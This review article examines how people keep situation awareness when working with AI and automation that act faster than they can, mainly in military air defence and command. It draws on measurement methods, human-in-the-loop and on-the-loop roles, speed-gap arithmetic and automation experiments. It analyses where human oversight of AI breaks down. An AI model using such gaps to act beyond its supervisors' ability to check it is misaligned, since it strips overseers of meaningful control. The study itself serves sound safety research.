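# Situation awareness when people work with AI that perceives and decides much faster than they can

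## Situation awareness, shared awareness and the human role in fast systems

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing setting, such as a cockpit, a control room or a battlefield. The idea took shape in research on fighter aircraft in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and is now part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Artificial intelligence has created a new problem for the field because it can merge the output of many sensors, rank targets or draft a battle plan in seconds, while trained staff need many minutes to understand and judge the same matter. Because of this speed gap, people who share a task with such software may still be working out one situation when it has already acted on the next, and they usually remain answerable for the result.

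### Three levels of awareness

Most researchers use a definition of situation awareness that the human-factors specialist Mica Endsley published in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

For example, a warship's radar might pick up an unidentified aircraft 60 kilometres away. At level 1 the air-defence operator sees the new track, reads its height and its speed of 250 metres a second, and notices that it does not answer the ship's electronic request for identification. At level 2 the operator combines these facts and recognises that the aircraft has left the civil air route and is descending towards the ship, which fits an attack but also an airliner in trouble. At level 3 the operator expects it overhead in four minutes. Endsley and Jones (1997) point out in *Situation Awareness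 Information Dominance & Information Warfare* that a novice may read the same data and get no further than level 1.

Situation awareness matters so much in command because experienced people seldom compare options. They recognise the kind of situation they are in, and that brings a familiar response to mind. Endsley and Jones cite a study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, 95% of which followed this pattern. If an operator mistakes an airliner for an attacker, reasoning carefully about which missile to use will not correct the mistake.

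Situation awareness is separate from the decision and the outcome. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction*, a 2022 paper, stresses that someone who understands a situation perfectly can still choose badly because they lack training, or choose well but be unable to carry out the action. This distinction matters when researchers try to measure awareness.

### Team awareness and shared awareness

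In a larger team, the operator works with a commander, who alone may order a missile launch, and a weapons controller, who prepares the launcher. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. If the commander needs to know that the aircraft has begun to climb, it is not enough for the operator to know. Shared situation awareness is narrower. It is the degree to which the members have the same picture of what they all need to know. They all need to know the aircraft's position and course, but not the condition of the launcher's motors. Endsley and Jones warn that passing every detail to everybody only creates noise.

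A crew can therefore have complete shared awareness but incomplete team awareness. Suppose all three members agree, correctly, on where the aircraft is and where it is going, but the weapons controller has overlooked a fault in the launcher. Complete team awareness, however, guarantees complete shared awareness, because people who each know everything their jobs require must also agree on what their jobs have in common. When team awareness is high but incomplete, the crew can still lack shared awareness on a critical point. It may hold nineteen of the twenty facts it needs, with the commander unaware that the aircraft is climbing. The average would be high even though the crew is split on the fact that settles whether to fire.

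Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Two people may both be right, one may be right and the other wrong, or both may be wrong, either in different ways or in the same way. Endsley and Jones regard being wrong in the same way as the most dangerous case, because no disagreement prompts a second look. In their example, both members of a two-person fighter crew hold the same false belief about their position until an alarm warns them of a mountain they did not expect.

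Teams build shared awareness by talking, looking at common displays and being in the same place, where everyone feels the same vibration and hears the same engine. They also rely on shared mental models, meaning similar ideas of how the equipment, the enemy and their colleagues behave. With similar models, people draw the same conclusion from the same data without needing to discuss it. Endsley and Jones cite a finding that better aircrews talked less than worse ones, which they attribute to shared models.

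### When software joins the team

If an AI system takes over identifying the aircraft, its "picture" consists of the data it holds and the labels and forecasts it computes from them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a large potential for mismatch between people and AI systems, because they draw on different sensors and interpret the input with different models. They also lack most of what lets a human crew keep a shared picture without talking.

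An AI assistant takes over some of the operator's work but also gives the operator more to keep track of. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, divides this into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness concerns the aircraft, as before. Agent awareness concerns which sensors feed the AI system, how confident it is in the label "hostile", whether its training covered this sort of aircraft, and what it will do next. Teamwork awareness concerns who is doing what, for example whether the operator or the software is supposed to challenge the aircraft by radio. In an older system that division of labour was fixed and the operator learned it once. The National Academies committee argues that where tasks can pass between person and machine during an operation, people have to keep their knowledge of the division up to date, like their knowledge of any other part of the situation.

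Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, consider agentic AI, meaning systems that choose and revise their own sequences of steps and may behave differently after an update. Most of the older work assumes, as research on human teams does, that repeated exchange brings teammates' understanding of a situation closer together. Lou, Lu and colleagues argue that a person may agree with an agentic system at one moment and have lost effective oversight of it soon after, because the plan they agreed on has changed. Their argument is theoretical and isn't supported by an experiment.

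Some researchers doubt that situation awareness should be studied in the individual's head. Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006 that awareness is distributed over people and machines, each holding a part. On this view, the operator need not know everything, as long as the right information reaches the right person or device at the right time. A pilot can be well enough informed to land an aircraft without knowing the calculations behind the wing-flap settings. The difference between these views matters when the machine is wrong, because a person who is there to catch the error must know enough to notice it. For that purpose, researchers still need to examine the individual's awareness.

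### How researchers measure awareness

Mantua (2023) observes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that military test programmes often require a new system to maintain or improve situation awareness, but have no standard way to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of fourteen earlier reviews, counted 38 measurement tools. Most of the results on people and fast machines come from four approaches.

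The best-supported tool is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The operator then answers factual questions, such as how high the unidentified aircraft is, whether it is inside missile range, and which track will reach the ship first. The experimenter scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. In Endsley's own literature review, SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5% of the 152 studies where researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all the evidence for SAGAT's validity traces back to Endsley's reviews, though these draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

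SAGAT can miss a good deal in a fast system. It samples a few moments, and it measures whether the operator understood the situation when the simulation froze, not how long the operator would have needed to regain that understanding. It also covers only what the researchers choose to ask, so a study that asks only about the aircraft will not reveal that the operator has lost track of the AI. Real operations cannot be paused for questions, and even exercises require compromises. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a US Army command exercise in which the questions appeared twice a day at set times, and the researchers had to know the events in advance to write them.

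Real-time probes avoid the freeze. The operator answers one question at a time while the work goes on and the displays stay visible. The researcher records accuracy as well as response time, a measure that seems useful for studying speed. The operator can look up the answer, so a correct reply may reflect knowing where to look. In the most common version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator may also put off a question until a calmer moment, which removes from the data the moments of overload that matter most here. SPAM detected expected differences in 64% of studies. It harmed performance or raised workload in six of fifteen studies, while SAGAT did so in none of eleven.

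Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, because people score their own awareness afterwards. But they mostly don't correlate with SAGAT scores, and instead reflect confidence and workload. An operator who never noticed an aircraft has no reason to give a low score. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success, regardless of what they knew at the time.

The remaining option is to infer awareness from performance, on the assumption that a crew that did well must have known what was going on. Bakdash and colleagues (2021), at the US Army Research Laboratory, combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measured awareness and performance, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Individual results could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. The National Academies committee cites 47 studies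 in which awareness did predict performance, which is compatible with this finding because many studies can find a positive effect even when the average effect is small. Awareness and performance are related, but too weakly to infer one from the other. The inference is weaker still when AI is on the team, because a ship whose software labels every track correctly will score well even if the operator is asleep.

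### Stages of automation and human roles

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four kinds of work that machines can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. On the warship, the radar collects returns, and software joins them into tracks and labels the tracks. The software may then rank the threats and propose a missile, and it may also launch one. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. In the late 1950s, the American air-defence network SAGE already did much of the work of the early stages. It generated tracks from many radars and highlighted the defences within range, while human operators gave the order to engage (CNAS, 2021).

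The human roles describe who has authority over the last stages. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop can intervene in a system that otherwise acts without approval. In outer-loop control, people set goals and limits and can change the system's behaviour or switch it off, but they do not check individual actions. Lawyers add a category for weapons with the human out of the loop, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes as robots that select targets and deliver force without human input. American policy does not require a human in the loop, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) set out to correct the officials and commentators who often say it does.

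These labels describe a person's authority but not whether the person can use it. Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" differently from lawyers. They mean that people who monitor automation lose awareness, and so detect failures late and take over badly. A commander who must approve every launch is legally in the loop but may be out of it in the human-factors sense. When a system works too fast, or on too much data, for people to manage by hand, the National Academies committee does not expect people supervising on the loop to step in before an error occurs. They may be able to turn the system off or change its behaviour afterwards, which is the same as outer-loop control.

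### Three kinds of speed

Claims that AI "speeds up" military decisions conflate faster information, faster recommendations and faster action, which have different effects on how much time a person has to think.

Suppose the crew has the full 240 seconds before the aircraft arrives. Working by hand, it spends 60 seconds plotting and identifying the track, 120 judging what the track means and what to do, and 30 ordering and launching a missile, which leaves 30 in reserve. Software that plots and identifies the track in 5 seconds gives the crew 55 more seconds to judge.

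Faster recommendations have a less certain effect. The screen shows "hostile, engage" after 6 seconds, but the commander may still need two minutes to check this against the evidence. The recommendation saves almost no time if the commander makes the full check, and approving it after ten seconds saves time only by giving up most of the judgement. A clear explanation of the reasons may shorten the check without weakening it, but experiments would have to measure by how much. AI systems that draft courses of action (proposed plans stating which forces do what and when) raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

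The effect of faster action depends on the human role. If launching takes 2 seconds instead of 30, a commander in the loop can wait 28 seconds longer before deciding. If the system fires 10 seconds after it labels a track unless somebody objects, the commander has 10 seconds to object, however far away the aircraft is.

The National Academies committee concluded that AI that helps people understand events is the most useful kind and the least likely to leave them out of the loop. AI that recommends actions can help if people can easily see the basis for its advice, though it may bias them. AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting, leaves people furthest out of the loop when it fails. The committee accepts that some tasks, such as cyber-defence, may happen too fast for any other kind. Endsley and Jones give another reason to prefer AI that helps with understanding.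 Trained people form good plans quickly once they understand the situation, so the time it takes to assess the situation largely determines how long the whole cycle takes.

Yet the time that faster information saves is available for human judgement only if nobody uses it for something else, and armed forces have strong reasons to do that. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition issued a new plan for its air operations every 72 hours instead of taking the usual weeks, and used the gain to keep Iraq on the defensive. An operator who receives each track 55 seconds sooner but has to handle four at once has less time for each than before.

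## Theory: why a faster partner can leave people with an outdated picture

Human-factors researchers worried about machines that outpace their supervisors long before AI could rank targets. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses computer-controlled industrial plants where an operator watches the process and takes over if something goes wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's sense of an irony as a solution that enlarges a problem instead of removing it. One of the more serious ironies is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well.

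### Why a person cannot check a faster machine

A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria. Bainbridge concludes that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, since that would require making the same decisions just as fast. The operator can only monitor at what Bainbridge calls a meta-level, by judging whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting a decision, so Bainbridge calls the monitoring task impossible.

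This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and it applies to some tasks better than others. Planning software may compare thousands of routes for a supply convoy, but an officer can see at a glance that the chosen one crosses a minefield. The argument is strongest where checking a decision takes about as much work as making it. An analyst who wants to know whether a building is really a headquarters has to go through much the same evidence as the software did. Machine learning makes checking harder, because Bainbridge's computer followed rules that somebody had written. The National Academies committee notes that many recent gains in AI come from "black-box" methods, whose reasoning people find hard to inspect even when they have plenty of time.

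Bainbridge also noted that an operator's picture of the plant takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides readings, they carried in their heads predictions and half-made decisions they could use later. Someone who has to take over from a computer at short notice has had no time to build this picture and acts on minimal information.

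Bainbridge bases the operator's role on how fast a failure develops. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. When failures develop somewhat faster, the operator needs responses practised until they take little thought, which leave time for a diagnosis. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argues, they should not build the plant.

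One way to let operators follow the details is to have the computer decide by methods they can understand and at a rate they can keep up with, even if this is technically less efficient. An armed force that bought AI to gain speed would then lose much of that advantage.

### What the National Academies committee asked for

The National Academies committee returned to the difference in pace in 2022, mostly to point out how little anyone knew about it. It asked researchers to find out how much shared awareness people need when they and an AI system work on different timescales, as in cyber operations or imagery analysis. It also wanted measures of team performance that account for members' different timing constraints and follow a team across shifts and software updates. Finally, it asked for ways to help people on the loop rebuild awareness quickly, since it expected their attention to be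 elsewhere most of the time.

The National Academies committee offered one useful measure, which divides the time a team member needs to resolve an uncertainty by the time available for the decision. The result should be far below 1. The committee defined this ratio for AI systems, but it works for people too. For example, the warship commander needs two minutes to check a "hostile" label. If the aircraft is four minutes away and the system can't fire without the commander's approval, the ratio is 0.5, which is already uncomfortably high. If the system fires ten seconds after labelling the track unless somebody objects, the ratio is 12.

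The committee also cites a NATO working group that listed five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system. People must have the freedom to choose, the ability to influence the system, and time to engage with it and change its behaviour. They must also understand the situation well enough and be able to predict what the system will do. A large speed gap removes that time, and it can also undermine understanding and prediction because people need time for both.

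The theory above does not establish what speed is too fast. The committee found that existing models of human-AI teams described the relevant factors but did not provide a way to calculate their effects. The examples below use simple arithmetic with invented numbers to show how the mechanism works.

### How people fall behind

People fall behind a faster AI because items arrive faster than they can check them, the world changes while they think, and the AI's own actions change it further.

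Suppose an AI system searches drone footage and flags 240 possible military vehicles an hour, or one every 15 seconds, and a proper check of each takes 45 seconds. A single operator who keeps up with every item has only a third of the time needed to check each one. The operator could instead check 80 items properly and ignore the other 160. If the operator checks every item properly in the order it arrived, after an hour they would only be finishing the 80th, which the AI flagged 40 minutes earlier, and the vehicle may have moved since.

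Checking everything properly takes 10,800 seconds of work in each hour, which would fully occupy three operators. Three are enough only if the items arrive at even intervals, every check takes exactly 45 seconds, and nobody takes a break. If items arrive at random, the backlog for three operators tends to grow without limit. With a fourth operator, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 23 seconds for a check to begin, assuming that the length of the checks also varies at random. A fifth operator cuts the wait to about 5 seconds.

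The example assumes that every item needs the same kind of check. In practice many would be obvious, and the AI could separate the easy cases from the hard ones, although people would then depend on the AI sorting them correctly. Extra staff also help only when the work can be divided, as it can when five analysts check five vehicles at once. The decision to attack cannot be divided among commanders in this way.

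A person's picture of a situation gets older while they think, even if they have only one item to consider. Suppose a commander looks at the situation, thinks for 60 seconds and then decides. If changes arrive at random, the chance that nothing has changed after t seconds is exp(−t/T), where T is the average time between changes. If changes come every 120 seconds on average, the chance that the commander's picture is still current when they decide is exp(−0.5), or 61%.

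Now suppose the AI also acts at random times, every 20 seconds on average, for example by moving a drone, jamming a radar or assigning a missile to a target. The two rates add, so something changes about every 17 seconds on average. The chance that the commander's picture is still current after a minute falls to exp(−3.5), or 3%. To get back to 61%, the commander would have to decide in less than 9 seconds.

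The AI's actions can also make events harder to interpret. If the AI jams an aircraft's radar and the aircraft turns away, an operator who doesn't know about the jamming may conclude that the aircraft was never a threat. Bainbridge described a similar effect in industrial plants, where automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. The readings look normal until the fault is too large for the computer to correct, when the operator takes over with little warning.

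The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Every change matters.** If only one in ten of the AI's actions affects the commander's decision, the chance rises from 3% to 45%.
- **Changes arrive at a steady average rate, independently of each other.** In combat they come in bursts. A picture then lasts longer than the formula suggests in quiet periods and less long in busy ones, when people have most to decide.
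- **The commander sees nothing new while thinking.** A colleague or an alert could report an important change, though each interruption also takes time.
- **The commander cannot predict the changes.** If the drone follows a route that the commander knows, its movement doesn't make the picture out of date. Good projection, the third level of situation awareness, can therefore make up for some of the speed gap.

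An outdated picture may still lead to the right decision, so the commander's chance of deciding well is higher than the 3% chance that nothing has changed.

### Representation mismatch and temporal mismatch

The commander might need a full minute for two reasons. The AI may present its information in a form that is hard to understand, which is a representation mismatch. Or the information may be clear, but weighing it still takes longer than the AI's cycle, which is a temporal mismatch. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced these terms in *RELIC* after four members of their own team tried two interfaces to an organisation of software agents.

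To see how the remedies differ, suppose that 40 of the commander's 60 seconds go on making sense of the display and 20 on judgement. A perfect display would remove the 40 seconds but not the 20. Stopping the AI from acting while the commander thinks would remove its changes but not those of the outside world. On the same invented figures, the chance that the picture is still current at the moment of decision would be:

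| | AI keeps acting | AI waits for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Present display, 60 seconds | 3% | 61% |
| Perfect display, 20 seconds | 31% | 85% |

A better display helps a great deal, but if the AI keeps acting, the person's picture of the situation is still more likely than not to be out of date. Making the AI wait helps more, but the AI gives up an average of three actions during a 60-second wait, compared with one during a 20-second wait. A clear display shortens the wait people need, so the AI gives up fewer actions, which is a reason to use the two remedies together.

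Remedies for representation mismatch include summaries, displays that highlight only what needs a decision, and training in how the AI presents its results. But the National Academies committee notes that people generally cannot absorb long explanations when their workload is high. It also describes a dispute over transparency, meaning how far a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Some researchers want more of this information in real time, because AI systems that learn will change and people's knowledge of them will become outdated. Others think that people in combat will be too busy to use it, so they must learn how the system behaves beforehand or review its actions afterwards. People on the loop are also often not paying attention to the AI, and a transparent display can't help them until they are.

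Very clear displays may also leave operators less able to deal with situations the displays do not cover. Bainbridge cites memory research suggesting that people remember material better when they have had to work out its meaning, so an operator who never has to think about the information may learn little about the process. Bainbridge raised this as a possibility and had no direct evidence for it.

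Addressing temporal mismatch requires changing the pace of the work or who decides. The AI can pause completely, or only before irreversible actions. Du and colleagues also suggest slowing selected tasks, setting a deadline for the human decision, or letting someone else decide when the deadline passes. But a pause doesn't help against an opponent who can do serious damage in the meantime. A more radical remedy is outer-loop control, where nobody has to judge individual actions in time.

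It may be hard to tell which mismatch is causing the trouble, because the person responds late in both cases. A simple test would be to stop the AI and leave the display unchanged. A person who is still confused after several minutes has a representation problem. If the person understands the display quickly but still needs a minute to decide, a better display will not help much. An experiment that varied the display and the AI's pace separately would show how much each contributes.

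### How much people and AI need to share

If people cannot keep up with everything the AI perceives, it matters how much of it they need to know. The National Academies committee applies Mica Endsley's idea of shared awareness to AI. It says people and AI systems need a consistent understanding of their common goals, their responsibilities and the state of the task. It also expects members of a human-AI team to know different things, because their roles differ.

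The distributed view of Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues goes further, since it allows teammates to have very different pictures as long as these are compatible. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues give the example of a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser. A fire-fighter reads on the analyser that the level of a toxic gas has passed a threshold, and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the fire-fighter pause in the doorway, realises that something is wrong and orders the crew back to the vehicles, without needing to see the reading.

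Stanton and colleagues argue that designers who aim for shared awareness may direct people's attention to the wrong things, because teammates have different purposes. Teammates' pictures of the situation may overlap briefly when the task requires it, but it matters more that each teammate can find out who knows what.

The speed gap gives this view some support. If each fact in a picture changes at random every 20 minutes on average, a picture of ten facts has a 61% chance of still being fully current after a minute, while a picture of forty has a 14% chance. A team that tries to share more facts therefore has to spend more of its time on updates.

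But compatible pictures also depend on time. The fire crew has enough time because the commander can react before the gas does serious harm. If information passes through three people in turn, each adds a delay. The distributed view also holds that one member can make up for another's loss of awareness, as when a colleague warns a fire-fighter who has not noticed the gas. This works only if the colleague knows about the gas, so catching errors requires some overlap in what team members know.

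Stanton and colleagues also studied the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, using the Royal Navy's simulators on land. An observer sat behind the officers and listened to their radio traffic, and the researchers then mapped who needed which knowledge at each stage of a mission. Most crew members looked at their own displays and spoke through headsets even when they sat side by side. Yet the two officers in charge of fighting the ship built a common picture from the screens in front of them, and the researchers considered it extremely important that they sat together. The officer of the watch, on the bridge, did not share the operations room's whole picture but kept an independent visual lookout, could overrule a manoeuvring order that seemed dangerous, and usually had time to do so. A person supervising a fast AI system may have the authority to intervene but lack an independent view of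 the situation and the time to act.

The frigate study described how an existing team worked but did not test whether more or less sharing would have made the team better. Stewart, Stanton and colleagues extended the approach to a radar aircraft in *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*. Sorensen's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness*, provides more direct evidence. It found a strong correlation between distributed awareness and good task performance. The more effective teams also communicated a great deal, which seems to conflict with the finding, cited by Endsley and Jones, that better aircrews talked less. Team organisation may explain some of the difference, since Sorensen found that it affected the link between awareness and performance. If good distributed awareness requires a lot of communication, a fast AI partner leaves less time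 for it.

*State-of-Science* reviews models of situation awareness in individuals, teams and whole systems, and concludes that no single approach suits every problem. In a human-AI team, compatible pictures of the situation may be enough for most roles, but a person whose job is to catch the AI's errors should ideally have a source of information other than the AI.

### The Agent Teaming Situation Awareness model

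Some researchers have tried to combine the two views. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, treat the person and the AI as two agents, each with its own repeating cycle. An agent's model of the situation guides its actions, which change the world or produce new information about it, and the results update the model. A third cycle, for the team, links what the members jointly understand, how they divide and control the work, and the world they act on. Information passes between the individual and team cycles through the "transactive" part, a term from the distributed view.

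Joint understanding in this model covers the team, the task and how team members communicate. It also depends on how much priority a person gives each piece of information. A driver may know that the car can signal for help, but that knowledge has little effect while the driver is watching a film.

Gao and colleagues use this case to show how the cycles can get out of sync. The car's software detects a hazard and gives a visual and an audible warning. The driver misses it at first because the film occupies their eyes and ears. By the time the driver notices the warning, the software may already have identified the hazard and predicted what will happen next. In Endsley's terms, the machine has reached level 3 while the person is only beginning level 1. The car then has to convey this information through a voice message or a display on the windscreen. The driver and the car share control for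 a while because the driver needs time to recover.

The model shows more clearly than the older ones that the person and the AI must each be aware of the other. The car in this example would have given a better warning if it had detected that the driver was watching a film. Gao and colleagues also doubt that more awareness is always better, and think that people need to be aware only of what is relevant to the present task and the next one. But the model does not specify how long either cycle takes, so it cannot be used to predict how much faster the AI can become before the team fails. Gao and colleagues call for experiments to test the model, and for ways to measure the team's awareness during the work.

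### The charge of circularity

Other critics doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that terms such as "situation awareness" and "complacency" replace one label with another without describing a mechanism, and are so broad that hardly any evidence could refute them. A related criticism, which *The danger of losing situation awareness* credits to John Flach, is that the reasoning is circular. If a pilot flies into a mountain, for example, an investigator may infer from the crash that the pilot had lost situation awareness, then cite that loss as the cause of the crash.

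Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concept of situation awareness. They argued that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance by comparing what a person believes with the true state of the situation, so evidence could contradict claims based on the concept.

The reply holds for experiments like those that use SAGAT, where participants answer questions before anyone knows how the task will end. The modest correlation that Bakdash and colleagues found between awareness and performance also shows that they are not the same thing. But the reply does not hold when an investigator has no measure of what the crew knew and infers it from the crash.

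For fast systems, investigators can avoid much of this difficulty by using system logs to find when the AI acted, when its information reached the operator's screen and how long the operator had before the action became irreversible. If a check is known to take 45 seconds and the operator had 10, investigators can identify lack of time as a possible explanation for the error without guessing what the operator was thinking.

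## Laboratory studies of people who supervise automation and take back control

Bainbridge argued that people who only watch a process learn too little about it to take over at short notice. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this idea in 1995. Participants in their experiment made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The system then failed, and the participants had to continue without it.

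### Watching compared with deciding

Endsley and Kiris compared five ways of dividing decisions between a participant and an expert system. With no automation, the participant decided everything. With decision support, the system made a recommendation and the participant chose. In two others, the system carried out its own choice, either once the participant agreed (a person in the loop) or unless the participant vetoed it (a person on the loop). With full automation, the participant could only watch.

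Participants who had left the decisions to the expert system had lower situation awareness than those who had worked by hand, and they took longer to decide after the system failed. The harm was greatest under full automation and smaller at the intermediate levels, where participants still had some part in each decision.

The participants' understanding suffered more than their perception. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), which applies this finding to drivers, someone who only monitors a car may still take in low-level information but understand less of how the situation is changing. On the warship, an operator in this state could still read the aircraft's height and speed but might not notice that together they fit an attack.

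This pattern helps to explain why monitoring reduces awareness. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, write that when people supervise a computer, their attention may lapse, they may trust it too much to check it, and their manual skills may fade. They may also process information passively, following what the computer does without working anything out for themselves. If the participants in the navigation experiment had just stopped looking, they should have missed the basic facts too. Skills have little time to fade during a laboratory session. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause, which fits the memory research that Bainbridge cited.

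Kaber and Endsley also describe a Boeing 747 flight over the Pacific in which the autopilot compensated for an engine that was gradually failing. The pilot did not notice the fault until the autopilot itself failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Passive monitoring may not have been the only reason the pilot noticed so late, because the autopilot also hid the symptoms.

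### Which parts of the task the computer does

In later experiments, Kaber and Endsley divided the work more finely, into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic.

Thirty university students then played a simple game at these levels. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they reached it. They gained points for each box they eliminated and lost points for each one they missed. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

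Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer gave the student full control three times at random moments, for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions. The experiment measured awareness and recovery from failure in separate trials, so it did not record what a student knew at the moment of taking over. It was also small, with 120 trials from thirty students, or an average of twelve for each level of automation. Only half of the trials included failures.

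The students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the work themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together, and Kaber and Endsley thought overload might be the reason. Designers of AI planners may face the same problem, because people have to read and compare the computer's suggestions while the original task continues.

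Endsley and Kaber gave a fuller analysis of the ten levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also had thirty participants. Awareness tended to be higher at the more automated levels, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found. Students working by hand in such a busy game may have had little attention left for the wider situation, but that is only a guess.

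A thesis from the same line of research, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, varied the share of time the computer was in charge, from none to all. This affected how hard the thirty participants felt they were working, but had little effect on their awareness compared with the level of automation. Regular spells of manual work may therefore improve awareness less than a permanent role in the right part of the task.

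Few of these experiments resemble military work, but Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied pilots in a targeting task. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer also made that decision. The pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation. Hancock recommended leaving weapon release to the pilots. The faster responses suggest that the pilots were more alert, but do not show that they would have noticed if the computer had identified the wrong target.

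*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (2024) also has a measurement problem. It links high automation to lower awareness, partly because participants' eyelids were about 1.4 millimetres less open under high automation, which the study interprets as a sign that they had relaxed. But their eyelids were also 1.7 to 2.1 millimetres less open when they received cues through two senses instead of one, and the study reports higher awareness in that condition. The same change in the eyes can't be reliable evidence for both conclusions. The finding about two-sense cues has better support, because participants also gave more correct answers.

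### The pooled results of eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of eighteen experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They considered the degree of automation higher if the computer did more of the work at a given stage, or if it also took on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

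The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked the results, treating any two as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no trend. If the most automated of three conditions did better than the other two, which were tied, tau would be 0.82.

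| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people did worse when they had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. They found no level of automation that gave the benefits without making people worse at taking over, which casts doubt on the earlier hope that intermediate levels would be best.

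The evidence that more automation reduces awareness is weaker than the average suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four, and rose in the two by Endsley and Kaber. The average fall was barely significant in a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10, which researchers would not normally call significant. The meta-analysis also inferred lost awareness from some errors, such as following bad advice from the computer, although awareness and performance are only weakly related.

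The harm from automation rose most sharply where the computer went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action helps people to remember and understand the situation. If they are right, an air-defence crew would lose more awareness of the situation with software that proposes which missile to fire than with software that only identifies the aircraft.

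The figure of −0.90 depends on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a failure. Both came from the same research group. Problems could plausibly arise at the boundary, which is consistent with the National Academies committee's preference for AI that helps people understand events. The experiments do not establish how large the effect would be in a command post.

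### Do the results apply to trained professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study industrial process control in realistic simulators, doubt that they do. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the eighteen experiments used participants who were not students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness, and none of the three found that it changed with the degree of automation.

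Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator, comparing four levels of automation for carrying out procedures. More automation greatly improved awareness and had no effect on routine performance or workload. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that operators who know a plant well may be able to use the attention that automation frees to follow what the plant is doing, whereas a student who has just learned a game may not know where to look.

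These results are a good reason not to apply figures from student experiments directly to military staff, but they don't show that professionals are safe from the out-of-the-loop problem. Of the four experiments and the nuclear study, only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people worked by hand after the automation failed, and it found no effect. The ranking method also treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so a study of professionals with few participants can score zero even if automation did some harm. Onnasch and colleagues checked whether expertise changed the trade-off and found that it did not, but they had only a few studies of experts to compare.

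Jamieson and Skraaning also question ranking systems by level of automation. Several airlines trained their pilots to use a fixed hierarchy of levels, then gave it up because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately. A crew can have a lot of automation in one part of its work and very little in another. A single scale also doesn't help designers decide, for example, whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with the automation.

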